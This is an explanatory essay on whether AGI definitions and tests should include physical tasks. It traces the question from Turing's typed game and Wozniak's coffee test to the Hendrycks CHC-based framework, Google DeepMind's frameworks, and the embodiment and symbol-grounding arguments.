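# Should Physical Ability Count Toward Artificial General Intelligence?

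## What the dispute is about and how it arose

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Researchers disagree about which tasks belong in that range. Some count only mental tasks, such as writing, calculating, planning and answering questions. Others also count physical work, such as cooking a meal or repairing a pipe, which requires a system to sense and move things in the world. The choice affects which machines qualify as AGI. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, pointed out in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that some government policies refer to AGI, so a different definition could change how those policies apply.

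Researchers can agree on what a machine can do and still disagree about whether it is artificial general intelligence (AGI). A system might solve open problems in mathematics as well as a research professor but, when connected to a robot, fail to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Some researchers would still call it AGI if it did as well in law, biology and programming as in mathematics. They think general intelligence consists of reasoning, learning and knowledge, and that a mathematician who loses the use of both hands has lost none of it. Others would not call it AGI, because they think a large part of what makes human intelligence general is the ability to handle unfamiliar surroundings. A ten-year-old can make coffee in a house she has never visited by looking around, guessing where people keep the spoons and changing course when a jar turns out to hold tea.

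The question rarely comes up for people, because almost every professor of mathematics can also do everyday physical tasks such as making coffee. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, AI systems can have some abilities without the others that usually accompany them in people, so a good score on a human test does not necessarily mean the same thing for a machine as for a person.

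A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, which lets researchers compare different systems or successive versions of the same one. It could be five hundred mathematics problems with known answers, or a test in which a robot makes coffee in a hundred kitchens and is scored on the number of drinkable cups. A robot's sensors are the parts that take in information, such as cameras, microphones, pressure pads and gauges that report the angle of each joint. Its actuators are the parts that produce movement, such as the motor in an elbow. Its policy is the software, now usually a trained neural network, that turns what the robot senses into movements. A robot can drop a cup because its camera missed a glass edge, its gripper was too weak, or its policy chose a bad movement, and a count of failures does not separate these causes.

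### Turing's typed conversation

The best-known test of machine intelligence excluded physical ability from the start. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator who cannot see, hear or touch the players exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part.

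Turing chose this arrangement deliberately, and he counted it an advantage that the game drew "a fairly sharp line" between a person's physical and intellectual capacities. He wrote that no engineer or chemist claimed to be able to make a material that would pass for human skin, and that even if one could, there would be little point in trying to make a thinking machine more human by dressing it in artificial flesh. He did not want to penalise a machine for being unable to win a beauty competition, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The players may boast about their strength or heroism, but the interrogator cannot ask them to prove it.

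Turing's argument is that a fair test of thinking should ignore anything that has no bearing on thinking. His examples are skin, beauty, strength and speed, which are physical features of a body. Finding one's way around an unfamiliar kitchen, however, is a skill that people learn and adapt. The rules of the game exclude it because it would require a practical demonstration, but nothing in Turing's remarks about artificial flesh justifies excluding it.

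Turing also knew that his game left out much of what a brain stores. He guessed that the brain uses most of its storage for visual impressions and only a very small fraction for higher kinds of thinking. When he estimated how much memory a machine would need to play well, he added that the figure held at least for a game against a blind man.

Other pioneers drew a less sharp line between mental and physical ability. In 1970, according to Scientific American, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon read Shakespeare, play office politics and grease a car.

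### Where the term AGI came from

The term "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in a discussion of war, in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud was writing about how new technology would affect the balance between rival powers. He saw danger partly in military production that needed no human workers, because a state with such factories could rearm quickly and its rivals would feel pressure to start rearming first.

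*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025) reprints Gubrud's definition in full. Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could be used in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need human intelligence. His examples include organising a mine or a factory, piloting an aeroplane and planning a battle. They leave his position on physical ability unclear. He wrote of replacing human brains, which suggests that he was not concerned with hands, yet a pilot controls a heavy machine in real time. He also did not require such systems to have any competence that their application does not strictly need. By that rule, a system for repairing engines might need hands, though one for planning battles would not.

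AI researchers arrived at the same term independently. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, recounts that he introduced it as the title of a book of research papers that appeared in 2005, after discussions with several contributors, including Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. They learned of Gubrud's paper only afterwards. Goertzel writes that the term appealed partly because it echoed "general intelligence" in psychology, the common factor that psychologists infer from IQ tests.

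In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) date this usage, in which the term means a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, to 2001. By "cognitive" they mean non-physical, and on their reading Legg and Goertzel did not require a robot. Mitchell told Scientific American that the term was a response to frustration with projects such as Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, which had mastered a single task. The people who adopted "AGI" wanted to return to the older goal of broadly capable, humanlike machines. Their complaint was about programs that could do only one thing, so they did not have to decide whether a general machine also needed physical abilities.

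Goertzel's later wording, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote from 2014, requires general scope and skill at generalising across different goals and contexts. It mentions neither cognitive nor physical tasks. Goertzel also helped write the document that set out the full rules for the best-known physical test of AGI.

### The coffee test

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak doubted in an interview that a robot would ever be able to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The remark dates from October 2009 at the latest, though later writers usually trace it to the magazine Fast Company in 2010. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) cites an interview from 2007. One participant had already turned the remark into a test by October 2009, when AGI researchers met at the University of Tennessee to draw up a roadmap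 for their field. His report on the meeting, the Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, sets out the rules under the name "the Wozniak Test". The 2012 article, which Goertzel co-wrote, repeats them almost word for word.

In the popular version, as worded in Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* in 2022, a machine must enter an average American home and figure out how to make coffee, which means finding the coffee machine, the coffee and a mug, adding water and pressing the right buttons. The roadmap version is more demanding. The robot starts at the front door of a typical house or apartment, where it must ring or knock, explain itself to the householder and go in when invited. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the robot's makers and no special knowledge of robotics. The robot must then find the kitchen, locate whatever supplies and equipment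 the house contains, make coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. Adams and colleagues also require the robot to avoid bumping into people, furniture or pets, respond properly if it has knocked on the wrong door, and cope with incomplete equipment, such as a drip pot without its top.

Much of the test has little to do with dexterity, because the robot also has to understand speech, read gestures, plan, and behave acceptably as a guest. The test's proposers wanted this combination, since the robot "has to find the problems as well as to solve them". It is therefore hard to tell from a failure which ability was missing, and a robot with excellent hands could fail because it misunderstood the word "decaf".

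The proposers also thought the test would be very hard to cheat on. They reasoned that programming every movement for every kitchen would cost too much, so the only economical route was a robot that could learn coffee-making and any similar chore. They made this guess about costs before large neural networks learned robot skills from recorded examples. A company might now pass by training a robot on coffee-making in thousands of homes, even if that robot could not change a light bulb. Adams and colleagues worried about a similar problem when they warned that a bundle of narrow programs, one for each task, could satisfy a long list of test tasks.

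They called the coffee test an equivalent of the Turing test for embodied AGI, meaning AGI with a body, not a condition that every AGI must meet. It was one of seven scenarios. In another, a machine without a body worked through the school reading curriculum. In some scenarios, researchers could replace fine motor control with an approximation or even a human stand-in. Yet the same article lists physical skills, tool use and navigation among the important abilities of human-level intelligence, and lists touch alongside vision.

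In 2022, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI, defined AGI as flexible and general intelligence, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's. He proposed five tasks to test for it. As Morris and colleagues list them, the machine should understand a film, understand a novel, work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, write a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbolic form. Only the cooking needs a robot. According to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, Marcus required success in at least three of the five tasks. A system could therefore meet his standard without being able to cook.

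### How physical tasks dropped out

Mitchell told Scientific American that the common definitions of AGI lost their link to the physical world when it became clear that machines would continue to have trouble handling objects. This difficulty is an example of what researchers call Moravec's paradox, the claim that what is easy for people is hard for machines and the reverse. The definitions narrowed first to cognitive tasks, and then to whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

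Several documents fit her account. Minsky's 1970 prediction included greasing a car, while most later definitions include no physical tasks. Morris and colleagues exclude physical tasks from their requirements, and in the same passage they mention that physical abilities seem to lag behind others. The "Turing-AGI Test" in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) closely matches the last stage she describes. The test is whether a computer can do work tasks as well as a skilled human, under the conditions of a remote worker who has a computer but no webcam.

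The chronology is less tidy than Mitchell's account. Turing excluded the body in 1950 on principle, not because robots had failed. The cognitive-tasks version was already in circulation when the roadmap group adopted the coffee test, so physical ability was dropped and then restored, partly by the same people. Mitchell's explanation is one researcher's recollection in a magazine interview, but it probably captures part of the cause. Some researchers dropped physical tasks because they thought them irrelevant to intelligence, and they would have done so even if robots had performed them well. The definition in the charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, leaves the matter open because it refers only to "most economically valuable work".

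| Date | Author | What the system must do | Do physical tasks count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Turing | Pass for a person in typed conversation | No |
| 1997 | Gubrud | Serve wherever industry or the military would need human intelligence | Unclear; flying an aeroplane is among the examples |
| Early 2000s | Legg and Goertzel | Do the cognitive tasks people can typically do | No |
| 2009 | Roadmap workshop, after Wozniak | Make coffee in a stranger's home | Yes |
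| 2018 | OpenAI | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Not stated |
| 2022 | Marcus | Succeed at three of five varied tasks | Yes, but a system can pass without them |
| 2023 | Morris and colleagues | Perform well on a wide range of non-physical tasks | Not required, though they add to generality |
| 2026 | *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* | Do a skilled remote worker's tasks | No |

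### Needing a body and testing a body

People who argue about these definitions often confuse the question of whether a machine needs a body to become intelligent with the question of whether a test of its intelligence should include physical tasks. Answering one doesn't settle the other. A machine might need to handle objects for years before it understood what "heavy" or "slippery" means, and then take only a written test. Another might learn everything from text and still be tested on whether it can make coffee by controlling a robot.

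Turing settled what to test at the start of his paper but left open how to build a machine that could pass. One of his suggestions was to write a program like a child's mind and educate it. This child machine would have no legs, so it could not go out to fill the coal scuttle, and it might have no eyes. Turing was not much troubled by this, because Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had shown that education can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. On his last page he asked which intellectual fields machines should start with. Many people, he wrote, would begin with a very abstract activity such as chess. Others might prefer to give the machine the best sense organs that money can buy and teach it English much as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which approach was right and thought researchers should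 try both.

Morris and colleagues make the same distinction. They accept that a machine may need a body to gain the knowledge of the world that some cognitive tasks require, which would make bodies critical to some routes to AGI. But they do not make physical ability a prerequisite for AGI.

Evidence about whether intelligence requires a body would not settle whether a test for artificial general intelligence should include physical tasks, such as making coffee. If robots that learn by touch turned out to reason better than systems that only read, that would be a reason to give machines bodies. If a system that had only read text outdid every living mathematician, that would show that mathematics does not require a body. Either result would leave the content of the test open. What belongs in the test depends in part on what someone wants the term for. An economist who wants to know which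 jobs a machine could take has a reason to include kitchen work, while a psychologist who wants to measure reasoning has a reason to leave it out.

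## The case for testing the mind alone

A psychologist who wants to measure reasoning has a practical reason to leave kitchen work out of the test, because a robot's score depends on its parts. Suppose an engineer loads the same policy onto two robots, one with a worn gripper. In fifty kitchens, the robot with the good gripper makes forty drinkable cups of coffee and the other makes twenty. The software is identical, so the difference comes from the grippers. Supporters of a cognitive-only definition, which excludes physical tasks, conclude that researchers should test general intelligence with tasks on which such parts make no difference.

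Three frameworks work this position out in detail, and their authors disagree about where the mind stops.

### How psychologists sort mental abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes the most complete version of this case. It defines AGI as an AI that at least equals the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", meaning the range of things it can do and how well it does each of them. Its thirty-three authors include the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, whose 2022 list of tests for AGI included cooking.

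To turn that sentence into a test, the authors needed a list of the abilities that make up human thinking. They took it from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory is based on a statistical method called factor analysis. Psychologists give many different tests to a large group of people and look at which scores rise and fall together. For instance, people who know many words also tend to know many facts. Factor analysis treats each test score as a weighted sum of a few underlying abilities that nobody observes directly, plus a remainder specific to that test. Psychologists estimate the weights from the correlations between the scores.

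CHC theory arranges abilities in layers. Narrow abilities, such as induction or scanning a picture for a path, are at the bottom, and related ones combine into broad abilities. The oldest broad abilities come from Cattell's distinction between fluid intelligence (reasoning in unfamiliar situations) and crystallised intelligence (learned knowledge and skill). Later researchers added others, such as working memory and processing speed. Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC theory the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, and note that the designers of almost all the major clinical intelligence tests have followed it, openly or implicitly, since the late 1990s.

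### Ten domains at ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the theory's broad abilities into ten domains, each worth 10% of a total they call the AGI Score. A system must score 100% to count as AGI. Within each domain, they divide the points among narrower skills and set a pass mark for many of them. To earn the points for transcribing clear speech, for example, a system must get fewer than 5.83% of the words wrong, the human error rate on the same recordings.

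| Domain | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
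| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a film watched last weekend | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Pick the flat pattern that will not fold into a given cube | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Respond as soon as a signal appears | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

These results count against the suspicion that leaving out physical tasks makes AGI easy to reach. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but it earned nothing for storing new memories and only 4 of a possible 10 percentage points for vision. The authors warn that the total can hide such gaps. A system that couldn't store long-term memories could still score 90%, even though it would forget everything between conversations. They therefore recommend publishing the ten separate results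 along with the total. They also concede that equal weights are one of many reasonable choices.

The tests also require a good deal of knowledge about the physical world. A system must judge from a short video whether a scene obeys the laws of physics, and must score at least 85% on an existing test of this skill. It must say whether the refrigerator is to the left or right of someone facing the kitchen window. It must know how objects fall, but it doesn't have to catch them. Supporters of the position think this is the right division, because knowledge of the physical world belongs to the mind, while catching depends on equipment.

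The scores are now a year old. In August 2026 the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the framework still gave 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5, and there seems to be no official score for a newer model. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical study of how AI use might change human thinking, still used GPT-5's results as its frontier-model figures in late September 2026, although OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by then. The 57% therefore measures a model from 2025 and does not show how far machines now are from the framework's standard.

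The argument over GPT-6 Astra went ahead without a score. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, by the consulting firm Forrester, recounts that Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. Marcus replied that Huang had given no evidence and no definition. Forrester criticised Marcus for arguing from ten requirements he had set out in a bet instead of the framework he had helped to write.

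People who agree to test only the mind can still disagree about whether a system is AGI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the families of definition he compared, only those based on task performance supported the claim, while those based on psychological testing, like that of Hendrycks and colleagues, did not. He chose and scored the definitions himself, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so his comparison is one researcher's reading and does not cover the newest models.

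### What the framework leaves out

CHC theory covers more than these ten domains. Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who has compiled the theory's lists of abilities and is one of the thirty-three authors, also includes several sensory and physical abilities. Olfactory ability is skill at detecting smells and telling them apart, and tactile ability is the same kind of skill with touch. Kinesthetic ability is the sense of where one's limbs are and how they are moving. Psychomotor ability is the precision, coordination and strength of movement, and psychomotor speed is how quickly and fluently a person moves.

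Hendrycks and colleagues have no tests of smell, touch, body position or dexterity. They keep some psychomotor speed, describing their speed tests as related to it "to a lesser extent". McGrew's lists also contain domain-specific knowledge, such as the expertise of a lawyer or a mechanic. Hendrycks and colleagues leave most of that out for an unrelated reason, which is that they compare a machine with one well-educated person rather than with the combined expertise of all well-educated people.

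They explain in one sentence that they omit motor skill and touch because they want to assess what the mind can do and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". This is the argument from the worn gripper, and it works well for some of the omitted abilities. Physical strength depends largely on muscle, or in a robot on the power of its motors, and a sharp sense of smell depends partly on the nose.

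The argument works less well for dexterity. Two people may have equally healthy hands, yet only one can play a piano sonata, because of practice. In a robot, the equivalent of that learned skill is the policy, which is software, and a better policy is not a better actuator. The sentence about actuators assumes an answer to how much of human motor skill lies in the mind, but that question needs evidence from psychology and neuroscience, including evidence on whether motor tests correlate with general intelligence.

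The paper tests sight and hearing by giving a system picture files and sound recordings, so the result depends on how well the system interprets them, not on the quality of its camera or microphone. An examiner could test touch the same way, by supplying recorded readings from pressure pads and asking whether a held cup is about to slip. The wish to ignore sensor quality therefore justifies keeping hardware out of the test, but it does not explain why the test leaves out the interpretation of touch.

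A better defence is that the omitted abilities have weaker support in CHC research. McGrew has described several of them as only tentatively identified, and clinicians' intelligence tests rarely measure them. But factor analysis can only group abilities that someone has chosen to test. If psychologists seldom tested touch or dexterity because they did not regard them as intelligence, the evidence is thin as a result of that decision and cannot independently justify it.

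The authors list the omission of kinesthetic abilities as a limitation, and they attribute these abilities to Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences. But CHC theory, which they adopted, also includes a kinesthetic ability, so leaving it out departs from that theory.

### Reaction times and a virtual mouse

Several of the tests come close to the abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues exclude. In the speed domain, they award 1% for simple reaction time. A system might have to output a letter as soon as it sees a blue flash, or say "beep" whenever a speaker uses the letter Q. They award another 1% for choosing quickly between responses, such as L for a left arrow and R for a right arrow. To earn each point, the system must at least match the average well-educated adult.

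A further 1% goes to pointer fluency. The system uses a mouse to draw as many rough circles as it can in 30 seconds, sketch a Tyrannosaurus, or close a row of browser tabs one by one. The authors link this test to movement time, a narrow ability in CHC theory. Because they do not assume that an AGI has a body, they allow it to use a virtual mouse, just as it uses virtual keys to write.

The framework tests control of movement, but only on a screen. Since AGI requires a score of 100%, a system would fall short if it were slow at drawing circles with a virtual mouse, but it would lose no points for never having controlled a hand. The authors could reply that a virtual mouse is the same for every system, so hardware cannot distort the comparison. But a simulated robot arm would also be the same for every system, so they could include one for the same reason.

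Speed raises the same problem as the worn gripper, because an AI model's reaction time depends on the chips it runs on. Moving the same model to faster chips could raise its score. GPT-5 earned 3% out of 10% for speed, partly because it was slow at handling images and sound. That slowness might have come partly from the model's design and partly from its equipment. The score does not distinguish between the two, even though the reason for leaving out motor skill was to separate the mind from its equipment.

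The framework also gives 3% for the AI's voice: 2% for natural-sounding speech and 1% for conversation without long delays or interruptions. In people, speaking clearly requires fine control of the tongue, lips and larynx. The visual tests include "embodied reasoning", which is assessed with a set of questions from Google's robotics researchers and has a pass mark of 80%. One question shows a picture of a suitcase with several coloured paths drawn on it and asks which path the zipper should follow to begin closing the suitcase, so the system has to choose the right movement but doesn't have to make it.

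### The reasons in the 2023 framework from Google DeepMind

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind had reached a similar definition two years earlier but gave less argument for it. They set out six principles for any definition of AGI, and the third restricts it to cognitive and metacognitive tasks. Metacognitive tasks include learning a new skill and knowing when to ask a person for help. The paragraph under this principle contains several different kinds of remarks that could be read as reasons for excluding physical work.

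"Levels of AGI" observes that most definitions already concentrate on non-physical tasks. This is a fair summary of the nine accounts it reviews, in which only Marcus's cooking task plainly requires a robot. The paper allows that OpenAI's "economically valuable work" might include physical work, but doubts that OpenAI meant this, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. However, the fact that most definitions share this focus does not show that it is the right one.

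The lag in physical abilities that "Levels of AGI" mentions concerns the state of robotics, not the nature of intelligence, and a machine's weakness at something is usually a reason to test it. The paper does not exclude other abilities for lagging. It rates the language models of 2023 as still at the lowest level, "Emerging", in mathematics and in tasks that depend on getting facts right, yet it keeps both in its definition.

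Their remark that a body may help a system gain knowledge of the world does concern intelligence, but it is about how a machine might become intelligent, and if anything it favours giving machines bodies. The authors make only one claim in the paragraph about what general intelligence includes, which is that physical ability increases a system's generality but is not necessary for AGI. So they concede that physical skill is part of being general, and they offer no argument that it is unnecessary for AGI.

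General ability does not mean the ability to do everything. A person who cannot swim or read music still has general intelligence, and a definition that required every human skill would exclude every human being. Morris and colleagues require only good performance on most cognitive tasks. This explains why AGI does not require any particular physical task, such as making coffee, but not why a system could fail every physical task and still count as AGI.

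The rating system does not reflect the concession about generality. Morris and colleagues grade performance on a scale from "Emerging" to "Superhuman", where "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult. They grade breadth only as narrow or general, and their general category consists of "non-physical tasks". Two systems that reach the Competent level in law, programming and science would therefore receive the same rating even if one of them could also cook and repair bicycles.

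The authors have revised the framework since 2023, renaming one of the upper levels, but the current text still gives the lag in robotics as a consideration. Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that the 2025 update still rated existing systems as Emerging. If robots caught up with language models, this consideration would no longer apply, and the principle would rest mainly on custom.

### Motor control in the 2026 framework

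Google DeepMind's next framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), shifts the boundary of general intelligence, which it divides into ten cognitive faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning and resisting habitual responses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Meredith Ringel Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg worked on both this framework and the 2023 one.

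"Generation" is the ability to produce outputs, and the authors include motor movements among them, alongside speech, text and computer control. An appendix defines motor control as the ability to control a body or robotic actuators, and lists it with tool use and computer control, such as pressing keys and moving a mouse. The authors explain generation with the example of a tennis player who always knows the best shot but cannot hit it. Knowing which shot to play belongs to reasoning and planning, while hitting it belongs to generation, and both count as cognitive.

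In 2026, Burnell and colleagues took nearly the opposite position to that of Hendrycks and colleagues, who had grouped motor skill with the equipment five months earlier. Burnell and colleagues count the execution of a movement among the faculties of the mind, along with the ability to learn skills through practice and remember them. They say that a generally intelligent system "should be expected to exhibit" the abilities in the taxonomy. Read literally, that would make control of a body or a robot part of AGI.

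Burnell and colleagues probably did not mean to require a robot. They describe their taxonomy as a starting point and accept that some aspects of human cognition may not matter for artificial systems. They also leave open how to combine the abilities within a faculty, mentioning simple aggregation and a more elaborate statistical model without choosing between them. That choice would determine whether a system needs a robot to pass. Suppose a system with no robot writes, speaks, controls a computer and uses tools better than 99% of people but scores zero for motor control. If an examiner averages its three results for actions, and then averages that figure with the results for text and speech, the system gets about 88 for generation, far above the human median. If the examiner requires at least the median on every listed ability, the system fails. The published profiles are of three hypothetical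 systems, so there is no real case to consult.

Comparing machines with people is another difficulty. The paper calls for a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education to do the same tasks under the same conditions as the machine. This is straightforward for a reading test, but in a test of motor control the person has a hand and the machine has a gripper, and the paper does not explain how to make those conditions equal. It also proposes evaluating a whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how the parts work. It acknowledges that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. Under that rule, a test of a robot would partly measure its gripper.

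Burnell and colleagues write that touch, smell and the perception of temperature could be very useful to a system that helps with cooking or manufacturing. They leave these senses out of their detailed taxonomy for now because it is unclear how important they are for intelligent behaviour. They also leave response speed out of the ten faculties, since it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they want examiners to measure it on every task.

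| Ability | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling a body or robot | Left out | Part of the generation faculty |
| Touch and smell | Left out | Mentioned as useful, but not set out in detail |
| Moving a mouse pointer | 1% of the score | Part of the generation faculty |
| Producing natural speech | 2% of the score | Part of the generation faculty |
| Speed of response | 10% of the score | Measured, but not a faculty |

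Both groups set out to measure cognition by drawing on psychology, but they disagree about motor control and speed. If the mind and its equipment had a clear natural boundary, two careful attempts to find it would probably have given more similar results.

### Is leaving out the body a value judgement?

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, had already criticised Morris and colleagues for excluding embodied tasks without explanation. They found the choice mysterious because physical tasks seem no harder to turn into a test than mental ones. They argued that ranking the mental above the physical is a judgement about which tasks are valuable, and that this choice affects what kinds of AI people build.

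They argue more broadly that "intelligence" is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. "Healthy" is another example. When we call someone healthy, we describe their body and also express approval, and a doctor who defines the word must decide which conditions count as good. Anyone who defines intelligence must likewise decide which abilities deserve the name, and they cannot make that decision by measurement alone.

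The charge that the choice was unexplained is mostly right. The 2023 paragraph does offer considerations, but they concern custom, the state of robotics and the value of a body for learning. The claim that physical tasks are no harder to test is half right. The rules of the coffee test were easy to write, but the test is hard to run fairly because each company would bring a different robot to a different kitchen, and the results would depend on the robots' grippers as well as their minds.

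Hendrycks and colleagues answer part of the objection. They give a reason for excluding physical ability and say they aim to describe AI at the level of an individual person, not AI that could run an economy. They call the latter "Replacement AI", and that term does cover physical tasks. Readers who disagree can therefore see the decision and argue with it. But the reason applies only to hardware and does not explain why the skill of using it is excluded. Nor do they argue that mental abilities alone should be called general intelligence.

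Supporters of the position might appeal to disability, but that argument counts against tests of sight and hearing as well as motor tests. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues report the criticism that standard intelligence tests are unfair to disabled people, and a definition of general intelligence that a paralysed person could not meet seems even worse. The framework of Hendrycks and colleagues has the same defect, because it gives 10% to visual processing, tested with pictures and videos, and 10% to auditory processing. A blind professor would lose most of the marks for vision, and a deaf one would lose most of those for hearing, though neither lacks general intelligence. Anyone who drops motor tests for the sake of disabled people should drop these as well, and Helen Keller, the deaf and blind writer whom Turing cited, is a good example of why.

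Burnell and colleagues answer a different part of the objection. They list motor control as a cognitive ability, so they do not need to justify excluding it. They postpone touch and smell because they are uncertain how much these senses matter to intelligent behaviour, and experiments could reduce that uncertainty. Deciding how much motor control should count within the faculty of generation still requires a value judgement, which they leave to whoever builds the tests.

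Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that including embodiment is as much a value judgement as leaving it out, so someone who requires a robot to make coffee must also explain why coffee matters. They do not claim that their objection settles the matter in favour of physical tasks. Their claim about consequences needs more support, because they present no evidence that a cognitive-only definition has drawn money or researchers away from robotics, and the suitcase question that Hendrycks and colleagues borrowed came from a Google team that was building robots.

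## The case that general intelligence needs a body

Anyone defining AGI has to justify including physical tasks or leaving them out. Researchers have made three different claims for the importance of a body. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argues that a machine's words mean nothing to it unless some of them connect to things it can sense and handle. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that intelligence develops through acting in the world. Others treat skilled action as the core of intelligence. All three claims are called "embodiment", so it is easy to accept one and assume the others. The first two are reasons to give machines bodies, but only the third is a reason to include physical tasks, such as making coffee, in a test for AGI.

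### How words get their meaning

Harnad set out the symbol grounding problem in 1990. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes it as the problem of how an AI system's symbols could have meaning independently of the people who interpret them. When a calculator displays a 7, the user knows that it stands for seven apples, but nothing in the calculator connects the 7 to apples.

Harnad illustrated the problem by imagining someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each definition contains more words she doesn't know, so she could search for years without finding out which word means "horse". An adult might work out the meanings by comparing Chinese with a language she already speaks, but a machine that starts with only the dictionary has no other language to compare it with.

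Harnad argues in *What It Feels Like To Hear Voices* (2008) that to escape the circle, people must learn the meanings of some words by sensing and acting before definitions can supply the rest. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can then learn "zebra" from a single sentence. *Physical AI* (2026), a book-length survey by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives the example of "heavy", which a person can associate with the effort of lifting something and the adjustments that keep a grip steady.

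This resembles the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules so well that his replies satisfy Chinese readers outside. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. *The Vector Grounding Problem* points out that Harnad's argument covers only symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules for handling symbols, while Searle's also covers neural networks. Harnad hoped to solve the problem by combining symbolic programs with neural networks. Today's language models are neural networks, so applying his 1990 argument to them requires showing that a network that learns from text is in the same position as the reader with the Chinese dictionary.

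There is some reason to think that a network trained only on text is like someone learning a language from a dictionary, since it learns how words relate to other words without encountering the things they describe. But its training text is much richer than a dictionary. It includes recipes, accident reports and complaints about collapsed shelves, written by people with firsthand experience of handling objects. Tan and Jaiswal (2023) argue in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* that this is still not enough. They say that any explanation of why a banana is ripe enough to eat depends on other people having eaten bananas of a similar colour without harm. They are right about where the knowledge came from, but it does not follow that everyone who has it must have eaten a banana. Most people who know that death cap mushrooms are poisonous learned it from someone else.

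### Could something think without senses?

The philosopher David Chalmers (2024) argues in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* that there could be "pure thinkers", beings that think but have no capacity to sense. He compares them with Zoe, an imaginary person whom the philosopher Uriah Kriegel invented to show that thinking can be a conscious experience separate from any sensation. Zoe is close to a pure thinker but not quite one, because Kriegel allows her some sensory processing and sensory experiences in her past.

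Arithmetic is an obvious subject for a pure thinker, since nobody needs to have seen a prime number to understand that there is no largest one. A sceptic could reply that the being's symbols would relate only to one another, like chess pieces, and would not be about anything. Chalmers disagrees, holding that a pure thinker's thoughts get their content from inference and that this content is fully truth-conditional, meaning the thoughts can be true or false depending on how things are.

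Chalmers's argument concerns what is possible. If it works, a machine's lack of senses does not by itself prove that it cannot think, but whether any existing language model does think remains an open question. It also does not follow that a pure thinker would understand "slippery" as well as it understands "prime". Chalmers acknowledges that some believers in sensory grounding, the strong externalists, would deny that such a being thinks. They hold that the content of a thought depends on the thinker's connections to the outside world.

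### Harnad's Total Turing Test

Harnad uses T2 for Turing's typed conversation and T3, or the Total Turing Test, for a test that also covers what people can do with the things they talk about, such as filling a kettle. In *Codes, communication and cognition* (2019), he writes that the candidate has to be a robot that can identify and interact with the things its words name, just as people do.

In 2008 he had set a lower requirement, a typed conversation. He thought a machine with only linguistic abilities was unlikely to pass even that test, because it would need a robot's abilities in order to learn what words mean, though the interrogator would never see it use them.

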